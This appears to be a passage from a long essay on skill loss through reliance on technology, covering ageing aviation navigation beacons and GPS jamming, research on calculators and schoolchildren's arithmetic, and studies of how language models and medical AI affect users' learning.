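The beacon network is in worse shape. Lawrence, who manages the FAA's navigation programmes, told a GPS users' committee in April 2026 that the agency would end work on the network that July for lack of money. By then the FAA had closed 215 beacons. It will keep more than it had planned, though it had not settled the final number. Most of its navigation beacons are over 30 years old, and it has no contract for buying replacements. It has more than 700 VORs to maintain and is considering taking parts from some to repair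 others. Flying magazine reported years earlier that over 95% were past their economic service life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion.

Low-altitude VOR coverage also has gaps. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to a charting committee, attributes them to the early end of the programme and to some beacons having a shorter range than expected, as test flights showed. Many beacons are also out of service, and the proposal says the resulting coverage is too complicated for pilots to work out for themselves. FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026) show that several members wanted pilots to have the information but opposed printing it on charts, and the committee left the matter open.

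Canada chose a much smaller network. Nav Canada (2026), which runs the country's air navigation, is keeping about 60 VOR beacons for long satellite outages and expects to finish replacing them by 2028. The new beacons may prove a better backup than several hundred old ones, at least for aircraft that can fly high enough to receive them.

Beacons are also of little use to pilots who are out of practice with them, like the airline pilots in Casner's simulator. The FAA asks pilots to keep practising beacon approaches and warns them not to load the approach into the GPS when they do. Airline aircraft must carry a navigation system that works without GPS, but many private aircraft don't have to if their GPS receiver uses the correction service.

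### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FAA put spoofing reports at an average of 900 a day worldwide, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*. ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events of all kinds from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day (EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*). The gap is too large to be a trend alone and probably reflects different ways of counting. Latvia still had hundreds of cases of disruption in June 2026, according to BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026).

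Official counts probably miss some cases in the United States. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such threats as they happen. There are even fewer figures for shipping. RNTF cites Georgia Tech researchers who identified 22 places worldwide where interference with ships is concentrated, but that count doesn't show how many ships were affected. Near land, a crew that loses GPS can use radar or take bearings on landmarks, but far out at sea a sextant is one of the few independent checks left.

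An accident in New Mexico shows what falling back from GPS to other navigation can involve. On the night of 14 May 2026, an air ambulance, a Beechcraft King Air, hit a mountain near Ruidoso, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS throughout the area at the time (Funk (2026), *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*). The FAA had issued a notice warning pilots about it. When the crew reported trouble, controllers gave them headings towards an instrument landing, and three other aircraft nearby also reported GPS disruptions (Newswav's *GPS went dark before deadly crash sparks new questions* (2026)).

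Controllers got the military to stop jamming GPS, then said it could resume because the crew were now approaching by sight (AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*). The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. In their preliminary report, investigators had not determined whether the jamming caused the crash. The crew had two backups, a controller's instructions and their own eyes, but neither gave much protection against a mistake at night in the mountains.

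### What an outage costs and what a backup costs

The British government cites an estimate that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours would cost the UK about £1.4 billion (Inside GNSS's *UK Commits £155 Million to eLoran, Timing and GNSS Monitoring*). The estimate assumes a one-day national outage, so it doesn't simply scale down to a jammer near one port or up to a month without signals. In *UK announces £155M investment in Timing Centre, eLoran, GNSS warning*, RNTF argues that all such government estimates are far too low, though RNTF has an interest in high estimates.

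Whether a backup is worth its cost depends heavily on how often the main system fails. On the government's figure, eLoran would repay its first £71 million by preventing about 5% of the losses from a single day-long outage. But if such an outage happened once a century, the average loss would be £14 million a year, and a network that cost more than that to run would be hard to justify on those grounds alone. The case is stronger because local jamming is already happening, and because a backup would help deter attacks, since an attacker gains less from jamming a country that can carry on without satellites.

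In most years, though, a backup costs money without preventing any harm. Closing it immediately saves one agency money but puts everyone who uses the signal at risk. FPRI's commentary added that Loran had outlived the people who built it and had no members of Congress or powerful contractors to defend it.

Rebuilding a backup costs more than maintaining it for another year. Britain's first payment for six transmitters would have run the whole American Loran-C network for about two and a half years. Closing Loran-C may still have saved money overall. At $36 million a year, the US has saved nearly $600 million since 2010, leaving aside inflation and the upgrade the system needed, and that might pay for a good part of a new network. The stronger objection to closing a backup is that a country can need one at a day's notice, but building one takes years.

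### Can institutions go back?

The third question was whether the means of going back to the older method disappear. For institutions they often do, and how badly depends on the kind of backup. The Navy went a decade without training officers in celestial navigation, but it could start teaching again with a textbook and some sextants. Once the government switches off a radio transmitter, nobody can navigate by it and the receivers become useless. The FAA's beacons are in between, because most still stand but the agency has no settled way to replace them as they wear out.

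The fourth question was what happens when use is cut, and jamming forces users to do without satellite navigation. Airliners can still navigate if working ground stations are in range. Before South Korea built an alternative, a jammed ship in the West Sea lost its position. A person might sometimes regain an old skill by practising again, but an institution's old capability returns only if someone funds it, builds it and trains people to use it.

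By the definitions used here, the Navy and the FAA have countered their dependence, though the Academy's three hours and the ageing beacons limit it only weakly. Loran-C in the United States comes closest to a ratchet of any case so far. Widespread use of GPS made the older system look unnecessary, its closure pushed the remaining users onto GPS, and a ship that loses GPS today has no American Loran signal to use instead. This loop depended on a budget decision rather than fading skill, and Congress could still pay to reverse it.

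## Calculators and arithmetic in schools

Calculators are the best-studied of the older tools, because many researchers have taught some classes with them and others without, then tested both. Over up to a year, pupils taught with calculators generally did about as well at pencil-and-paper arithmetic as those taught without them. Over a longer period, however, university students in Canada and Northern Ireland have become less fluent at arithmetic since the early 1990s, though it is hard to tell how much calculators contributed.

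### The dispute of the 1970s and 1980s

Canon announced the first production of a hand-held electronic calculator in Tokyo in 1970. Four years later the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) was encouraging teachers to use calculators in class, although a basic model still cost nearly $50.

Some supporters of calculators wanted schools to change what they taught as well as how they taught it. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, a 1997 review, describe two influential English papers from the late 1970s, by Girling and Plunkett. Both expected mental arithmetic to become more important and standard written methods, such as long division, to decline or even die out. The Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association's *Monograph No. 5* (1977) included an article called "Computational Skill is Passé", alongside the proceedings of a symposium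 sponsored by Rockwell, which made calculators. Education Week (1988) reported that Anthony Ralston, who chaired a US task force on the mathematics curriculum, told a teachers' meeting that year that there was as much "knowing through doing" with calculators as with pencil and paper. He thought schools should develop pupils' reasoning and leave to machines the skills that machines performed faster.

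Opponents replied that children learn to think about numbers by working with them. In a 2005 report quoted by The Hechinger Report, the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation argued that calculators let pupils reach answers without thinking and so defeat the purpose of teaching arithmetic to young children. The foundation did not object to calculators in high school science classes. Many teachers were also uneasy, and surveys found that significant numbers of teachers and pupils considered using a calculator cheating.

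The two sides disagreed partly about values. A pupil who can't do written arithmetic without a calculator has lost very little if the skill matters only for getting answers, but much more if it is also a foundation for algebra. Whether calculators weaken pupils' arithmetic is a question of fact, and researchers began testing it almost at once.

Schools adopted calculators slowly, despite the argument over them. By 1982 fewer than 20% of American elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. An international study of 19 countries around the same time found that calculators had had negligible influence on mathematics teaching. In 1992 an English writer, Costello, called the calculator a "failed revolution", meaning that the revolution had never taken place.

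### What the pooled studies found

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports containing 529 measurements of how calculators affected pupils' achievement and attitudes. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986. In most of the studies, some classes used calculators during ordinary mathematics lessons while others covered the same material without them.

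Average pupils who had used calculators got better at basic pencil-and-paper skills, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. The pencil-and-paper skills of pupils of high or low ability neither improved nor declined. The studies covered Grades 3 to 9 best and provided little evidence about the youngest children.

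Hembree's study does not explain the Grade 4 result. American pupils of that age are usually still practising multiplication and division, so a calculator may replace practice when they need it most. The result may also be due to chance, since dividing the data by grade and ability creates many groups, any one of which could look unusual.

Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000), updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. A journal version in 2003 covered 54. The table gives some of the dissertation's average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means pupils taught with calculators did better.

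| Skill | No calculator in the test | Calculator allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.16 in mixed-ability classes |
| Problem solving | 0.12 | 0.20 in Grades 6–12, leaving out low-ability pupils |

The two columns differ in whether pupils could use a calculator in the test, so one shows their unaided performance and the other shows what they can do with the calculator. In mixed-ability classes, most of the gain in computation came from using the calculator during the test. An average pupil taught with a calculator would score at about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group when allowed to use it, but only at about the 53rd without it.

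Calculators help students do arithmetic, but not work out which arithmetic a question requires. Boyle and Farreras (2015), in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, gave 200 students ten elementary arithmetic questions and randomly assigned calculators to 103 of them. In the calculator group, 56% answered every question correctly, compared with 33% in the other group. Nobody with a calculator got 92 × 34 wrong, while 22 of the 97 students without one did. But on a question about how much money two girls had in total, where one had 95 cents more than the other, 18 students with calculators and 20 without gave the wrong answer.

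Higher scores in tests that allow calculators therefore do not prove that calculators do no harm. But Ellington also found little sign of harm, on average, in tests without calculators. Low-ability pupils improved at pencil-and-paper computation by enough to move an average member of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

Some of the less prominent results are more worrying. Pupils who had used graphing calculators scored 0.27 standard deviations lower at pencil-and-paper computation, a statistically significant difference. This result is fragile, since two more studies finding no effect would make it insignificant, by Ellington's calculation. Even so, it fits badly with the dissertation's general conclusion that pupils keep their paper skills with all types of calculator. High-ability pupils also did worse at computation on paper, by about 0.31 standard deviations, but the studies disagreed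 too widely for that average to mean much.

The evidence is thinnest on whether skills last. Only four measurements compared how well pupils retained basic skills when tested later without a calculator. All four slightly favoured the pupils taught without calculators. The average effect was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.11, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a small gain. No study in the collection measured pupils' ability to estimate an answer, although estimation is how someone would notice that they had entered the wrong numbers into a calculator.

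### Why a year is not long enough

Reviewers have mostly accepted that calculators do little harm in the short run. In 2008 the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report* found only 11 studies that met its strict criteria, all but one of them at least 20 years old. These studies showed limited or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over up to a year.

The panel still warned that calculators would harm fluency to the degree that they hindered automaticity, the ability to recall a fact such as 7 × 8 without working it out. Algebra teachers it surveyed also listed calculator use in earlier grades among their concerns. Teachers' impressions are weak evidence about causes, but teachers see pupils after several years of calculator use, which the experiments did not cover.

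A 2018 review for two British charities, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the Nuffield Foundation, was more favourable. It covered pupils aged 9 to 14. The EEF's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that calculators can improve calculation and problem solving if teachers also teach mental methods. It recommends regular but not daily use in primary school and more frequent access in secondary school. According to a passage quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, pupils taught this way improve in general arithmetic and are likely to use calculators less often but more sensibly. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as high.

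The American panel and the British reviewers differ mainly in emphasis. Neither concluded that calculators damage arithmetic when teachers use them well, and the British advice depends on teachers continuing to teach mental arithmetic. Foxman and Duffin had already pointed out that schools in research projects get support and guidance that ordinary schools do not, so a good result in a project school doesn't show what happens when a teacher simply hands out calculators.

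A larger problem is that all these studies compare classes within the same school system. Suppose a country decides that calculators have made long division unnecessary and halves the time spent on it. Both groups in an experiment would then get less practice, and the experiment would find no difference between them even if both were much worse at long division than their parents. The early studies are also biased because most of their pupils had probably started arithmetic before calculators were in the classroom. Their results apply best to children who first learn some arithmetic without a calculator.

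### Does it help to learn the skill before using the tool?

*Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports a study by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz in which calculator use made no difference to elementary pupils who already had a solid grasp of multiplication but had a negative effect on those who struggled with it.

This result is plausible. A child who already knows that 6 × 7 is 42 loses little by reading it off a screen, but one who is still learning misses a chance to work the answer out and remember it. The result also fits an early American review (Suydam, 1979), which concluded that calculators did not harm calculation skills as long as pupils had learned the basics first.

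Ellington's finding that low-ability pupils gained the most at pencil-and-paper computation seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two studies may have involved different kinds of children. A 15-year-old in a low mathematics set may know most multiplication facts, while a bright eight-year-old may not. What the calculator replaces also matters. It can spare a weak pupil tedious arithmetic during a lesson on percentages, leaving more attention for the method, or it can supply the multiplication facts that the lesson is supposed to teach. The safest reading is that prior knowledge of the particular skill matters more than general ability.

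Children do not always have to learn arithmetic before they use calculators. From 1986, an English project called the Calculator Aware Number Curriculum (CAN) gave children calculators to explore from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods. According to its evaluator, the children's mental arithmetic developed alongside their use of calculators, and many met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual. A similar Australian project in the early 1990s had very similar results, and it is better evidence because it included comparison groups without calculators.

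Foxman and Duffin concluded that schools had two proven ways to teach children to be good with numbers. They could develop mental calculation before allowing calculators, or develop it alongside calculator use from the start. Both approaches require a lot of mental arithmetic, and Britain had not widely adopted either. Schools that let children use calculators without teaching mental methods would be following neither approach.

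Mental arithmetic also helps people catch the calculator's mistakes and, more often, their own. The Education Endowment Foundation gives the example of 4,271.3 × 289.6. A pupil who can't work that out mentally can still estimate it as 4,000 × 300, or 1.2 million, and see that a displayed answer of about 123,000 must be wrong.

LaCour and colleagues (2019) tested whether college students notice such errors. They programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to some problems and looked for signs of suspicion, such as students repeating a calculation or overriding the answer. Very few students became suspicious, though those with better numerical skills were more likely to. People normally have good reason to trust a calculator, so missing an error in an experiment is not proof of lost skill. But the result shows how a person with weak arithmetic can depend on a calculator both for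 the answer and for assurance that the answer is right.

### Have whole generations become less fluent?

To compare the arithmetic skills of different generations, researchers have to give similar people the same problems many years apart. The best-known series of tests comes from Carleton University in Ottawa, where the psychologist Jo-Anne LeFevre has tested students since about 1990. Students that year solved an average of 80 problems such as 25 + 73 + 16 in a set time, according to University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students*, and the average had dropped markedly 15 years later.

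The detailed data in LeFevre's technical report run from the early 1990s to 2005. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) extends the comparison to 2010. The students were aged 18 to 24, came from a variety of degree courses, and answered questions such as 52 − 19 and 127 × 9 on paper. Their fluency, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, fell by about half between the early 1990s and 2010.

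The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. In the same article, LeFevre and colleagues put it at 25 to 40% over 20 years, across several studies. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* reports a 20% decline between students educated in the 1980s and those educated in the 1990s. These figures cover different periods and groups, but even a 20% decline would be substantial in so short a time.

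The students still understood what arithmetic means, but they were slow at division. In unpublished work, LeFevre and a colleague found that students recalled the answers to simple divisions such as 48 ÷ 6 only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted six repeatedly, built up from a fact they knew, such as 6 × 6, or guessed. The researchers also found that students were unsure how to multiply or subtract larger numbers on paper.

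In Northern Ireland, psychology students' average score on a test of mathematical reasoning fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in 2002. Psychology students averaged 46% in 2013, so overall scores seem to have stopped falling. But LeFevre and colleagues report that performance on the test's calculation items declined markedly over three decades.

Carleton's students also reported when they had first used a calculator, and their answers correlated with the decline. This is the most direct evidence against calculators in the series, but it isn't strong. Students may misremember what they did at age seven, and schools that introduced calculators early may also have given pupils less arithmetic practice.

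LeFevre and colleagues put more weight on the curriculum. In the late 1990s many Canadian provinces spread mathematics teaching over more topics, including geometry, measurement and data. Ontario's curriculum came to list 50 to 75 specific expectations for each grade, and it encouraged pupils to try several strategies for a sum without making the quickest one a goal. Teachers told the researchers they had too little time for practice.

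This is probably not the whole explanation, because students aged 18 to 24 in 2005 were nine between 1990 and 1996, so most of them should have learned their multiplication tables before the late-1990s changes. Those changes could explain more of the decline between 2005 and 2010. Universities may also have admitted a broader range of students over time, which would lower average scores even if schooling had not changed.

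Dutch national surveys avoid that last problem because they test children in primary school. Between 1987 and 2004, pupils at the end of primary school became worse at written multiplication and division but better at estimating. Over the same period, schools adopted a teaching style that gave less weight to standard written methods, and more pupils tried to solve hard problems without writing anything down. This mixed pattern is easier to explain by a change in what schools taught than by a general loss of ability.

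English results from the 1980s look similar. Scores on number questions were already low in 1981, before most schools had calculators. They fell further by 1987, as calculators spread, while scores in probability and statistics rose. Pupils may simply have spent less time on number and more on probability and statistics.

The curriculum and the calculator are partly linked as causes, though. Girling and Plunkett wanted schools to cut back on written methods because calculators existed. So did some contributors to the NCTM's 1992 yearbook, who suggested that the standard written methods were no longer useful. If schools teach less arithmetic because they expect machines to do it, the calculator can reduce pupils' fluency even in a classroom where nobody uses one. None of these studies can show how large that effect was.

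Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. In a study by Jamie Campbell of the University of Saskatchewan, described in HealthDay's *Go Figure*, students educated in China solved problems in their heads faster than students educated in Canada, though both groups got the right answers. Chinese elementary and middle schools rarely used calculators, but they differ from Canadian schools in many other ways. In a 1991 comparison of up to 20 countries, Korea and Switzerland introduced calculators late and did well, while England and the United States allowed calculators freely and scored poorly on number. But France and the Soviet Union did well without banning them, and Foxman and Duffin saw little or no correlation overall.

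Within England, pupils with more experience of calculators tended to score higher on number questions. Foxman and Duffin suggest that children from richer families may simply have had more access to calculators.

The newest Canadian figures are worse still, but they cover mathematics in general, not just arithmetic without a calculator. Tramonte and Emery (2026) estimate that between 2009 and 2025 the mathematics proficiency of the median 15-year-old fell by the equivalent of 2.1 years of learning in Quebec and 4.8 years in New Brunswick, with the other provinces in between. These figures can't show whether arithmetic fluency kept falling after 2010 or whether calculators contributed to the decline.

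### Which exam rules lasted?

An exam that bans calculators gives pupils and teachers a reason to keep practising arithmetic. Governments and exam boards have imposed such bans, lifted them and sometimes brought them back.

England initially moved towards using calculators in schools. By 1978 most of its exam boards allowed them in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds. In 1982 a government committee of inquiry under W. H. Cockcroft judged that there was strong evidence that calculators did not harm basic computation. It asked boards to let all pupils use them in exams by 1985, and expected calculators to replace logarithm tables.

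Support for calculators in schools weakened in the 1990s. University teachers complained about the mathematics of new undergraduates, and some blamed calculators. By 1997 the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in national tests and exams. The mathematics GCSE, which pupils in England take at 16, still has one paper without a calculator and two with.

Until 2013 the national tests for 11-year-olds included one paper that allowed calculators, but from 2014 ministers banned them from the tests altogether. The Education Endowment Foundation treats the ban as compatible with using calculators in lessons, since pupils don't generally take dictionaries into spelling tests but should still learn to use them. The ban removed one reason for primary teachers to spend time on calculators, though many had already been reluctant to use them.

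The United States moved in the opposite direction. The SAT, a university admissions test, had allowed calculators since 1994. In 2016 the College Board, which runs it, added a no-calculator mathematics section. It moved the test to computers in 2023 abroad and in 2024 in the United States. With that change, it merged the two mathematics sections, allowed calculators throughout and built a graphing calculator into the software.

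In the 1990s, some school systems delayed the use of calculators. Japan and Korea kept them out of classrooms until quite late in secondary education, while Hong Kong and Singapore introduced them at about the age of 13 or 14. The large international study of 1995 collected data on calculator use only at that age, so its results were misleading. Pupils in Hong Kong and Singapore appeared to be heavy users with excellent scores, but they had learned arithmetic without calculators and had only just begun to use them.

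England's rules may have lasted longer than the SAT's partly because the government controls both the curriculum and the tests. A government that requires pupils to learn long division has reason to check that they can do it by hand. The College Board writes the SAT, an admissions test, but does not decide what schools teach. Dropping its rule also allowed it to use a single section, which made the exam simpler and shorter.

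The bans' effect on pupils' arithmetic is harder to establish. In the same year as the ban at age 11, England introduced a new national curriculum with more emphasis on written calculation, and two years later it added a separate arithmetic paper. Those changes could explain any later improvement. Removing calculators in some areas first would have allowed a comparison, but England changed the rule everywhere at once.

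### Adults who learned arithmetic first

The four questions have different answers for adults who once learned arithmetic without a calculator and for children who may never have done so.

Nobody seems to have tested the same adults before and after years of calculator use. Mental skills fade without practice, so some loss is likely. Standing (2006) gave ten questions to 75 university students in Canada and found that those further into their degrees did worse, which might suggest that skills fade after school. Boyle and Farreras later gave the same questions to 200 students and found no such pattern. Age did not predict the score in either study.

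There is also little sign that adults use calculators more because their arithmetic has declined. Calculators are quick, nearly free and almost always right, so even people who are good at arithmetic have reason to use them. Some people also don't realise that their arithmetic is weak. More than half of Boyle and Farreras's students believed they had answered every question correctly, while 45% had.

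An adult who wants to go back to doing arithmetic by hand needs a pencil and perhaps an old textbook. Logarithm tables have largely disappeared, but few people have any reason to want them back. If trained typists could recover their speed after decades without practice, an adult who once knew the times tables can probably relearn them fairly quickly, though none of the calculator studies tested this. Adults may well depend on calculators for long division, but there is no evidence that this dependence is becoming harder to reverse.

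### Children who had the calculator from the start

Experiments show that using calculators in class for a year has little effect on children's unaided arithmetic on average. The risk is greater for children who have not yet learned the facts the calculator supplies. They may fail to acquire the skill, and the problem may not show up until they reach algebra. Arithmetic fluency has declined over decades in several places, but changes in teaching explain at least part of the decline.

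Weaker arithmetic may lead to more calculator use, which weakens arithmetic further. This loop is more plausible for children than for adults. Children who struggle with multiplication have the most reason to use a calculator, and in Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's study, such children were the ones it harmed. No researcher has followed pupils long enough to observe the full loop. The British review suggests otherwise, since pupils who learned mental methods alongside calculators were likely to use calculators less.

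Children who depend on calculators need their school to teach them to work without one. A pupil who never learned long division needs a teacher who has time for it in the syllabus. Schools almost everywhere still teach arithmetic, so pupils can still get this help. It could become harder to get if a syllabus dropped written methods for so long that new teachers had never learned them either.

In tests without calculators, most pupils who learned with one do about as well as those who learned without. This is more encouraging than the findings on pilots and map-readers, but it comes from classes that kept practising arithmetic throughout. There is much less evidence on pupils who did not keep practising.

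In England, the exams at 11 and 16 clearly counter dependence on calculators, at least while children are at school. After 16, hardly anyone has to do long division in an exam, whereas airline pilots go back to the simulator throughout their careers.

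## What language models have done to users' skills so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the longest records of its effect on people's skills cover about three years, and some of the main experiments lasted only minutes. People who have a language model do a task for them tend to do worse when they try the same kind of task alone soon afterwards, but those who use it for hints or explanations mostly do not. It is much less certain that experienced professionals lose skills they already had. Many people have become reluctant to work without AI, but this seems to be mainly because it makes them faster.

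### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

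| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the real effect of using AI. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People in the control group who could not do fractions failed that check, but those in the AI group could pass it by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

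In the second experiment, Liu's team gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used them to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that vanished when the assistant did, in case the sudden change of screen had put people off. The gap shrank to six points but remained statistically significant. This was the largest and best-designed of the three experiments, so six points is the better estimate for fractions.

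In the third experiment, people had access to GPT-5 for only five SAT practice reading questions and then did worse on three more without it. This suggests that the effect is not limited to arithmetic, although its size is uncertain because the sample was smaller.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. Those who had mainly sought answers also scored 11 points lower than on their first test, while the controls scored about the same on both.

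Participants chose how to use the assistant, so less motivated people may have been more likely both to copy answers and to try less hard later. The 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, well above the controls' score, even though both groups had practised without help. This suggests that motivation or other existing differences between participants affected the results.

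The controls did better partly because they had done 11 or 12 more problems by themselves, like the students in Florean's map experiment who had practised without visual aids, and not because the AI users had forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that expectations also changed, because working something out may feel slower and harder after a few instant answers. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted even an hour.

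### Trials in classrooms and at work

In one of the longer trials, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 high-school mathematics students for a semester. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A third group, whose version of GPT-4 was set up to give hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

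Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that students who practised with the unrestricted chatbot did not recognise that it had harmed their later performance.

Barcaui (2025) had the longest follow-up of any of these trials, at 45 days. Its 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods, and later took a surprise test. According to Fan, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This is best read as a failure to acquire knowledge, since they had used the chatbot from the start.

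Some trials found harm, but Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a benefit. They gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant and tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had had access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, as in Liu's experiment, the trial shows that access helped on average but does not show that asking for explanations caused the gains.

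Experienced workers can also learn less about something new when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional programmers learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, in a single session. Those with AI were not significantly faster than those without it, and they scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower on a quiz afterwards. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports that they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Programmers need these abilities to check AI-written code. A meta-analysis of coding studies, cited by Maier and colleagues, found that AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning.

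The best-known study of writing with language models provides some of the weakest evidence about lost skill. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants wrote for 20 minutes in each of three sessions over four months, according to Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. The ChatGPT users were worse at quoting from what they had just written, and their recordings showed weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different brain regions was less coordinated. These results are what one would expect of people doing less of the work, just as hippocampal activity differed when people followed directions through London.

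Only a fourth session tested what happened without the tool, and only 18 volunteers took part. Some who had been using ChatGPT now wrote unaided, while others who had written unaided now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). But they were writing without tools for the first time in the study, whereas the no-tools group had already done so three times. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued in a published comment for a more conservative reading. Kosmyna says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

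### Three years of mathematics homework

Trials show what AI can do to learning, but not how much it has changed ordinary study. The best evidence of that change comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning sessions from 2015 to 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

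The study compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading a graph and moving parts of it on the screen. If students had simply become faster, or if ALEKS had changed its courses, the time spent on both kinds should have changed together.

Before ChatGPT, the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems rose and fell almost together. Afterwards, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems, and the difference reached 27% after eleven quarters. It was 31% for high-school students, 9% for middle-school students and undetectable in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use chatbots. In supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI, there was no such trend.

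The researchers also checked whether students had retained the material, using supervised test questions that ALEKS had picked regardless of how well each student was doing. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a student's chance of getting a question right from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test.

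The reversal between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI. The size of the loss is less certain, because the supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall in the odds of 2% to 44%. The researchers did not observe who used AI. They compared successive groups of students rather than following the same people, so their result shows that newer students know less of this material, not that anyone has forgotten it. They estimated a steady decline each quarter, so their headline figures cannot show whether the decline had begun to level off by 2025.

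### Doctors who already had the skill

These studies mainly concern people who were still learning. The most direct evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, and it involves image-recognition AI rather than a language model. The doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera, and the AI flags possible ones on the video.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

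The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but this was an observational study. The doctors may have seen different patients in the second period, or something else at the centres may have changed. Six months is also too short to show whether the fall would have continued, stopped or reversed.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

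| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that this group's results after they stopped using AI were about the same as before they started, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. Three of the seven doctors in this group did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes the group's result less certain.

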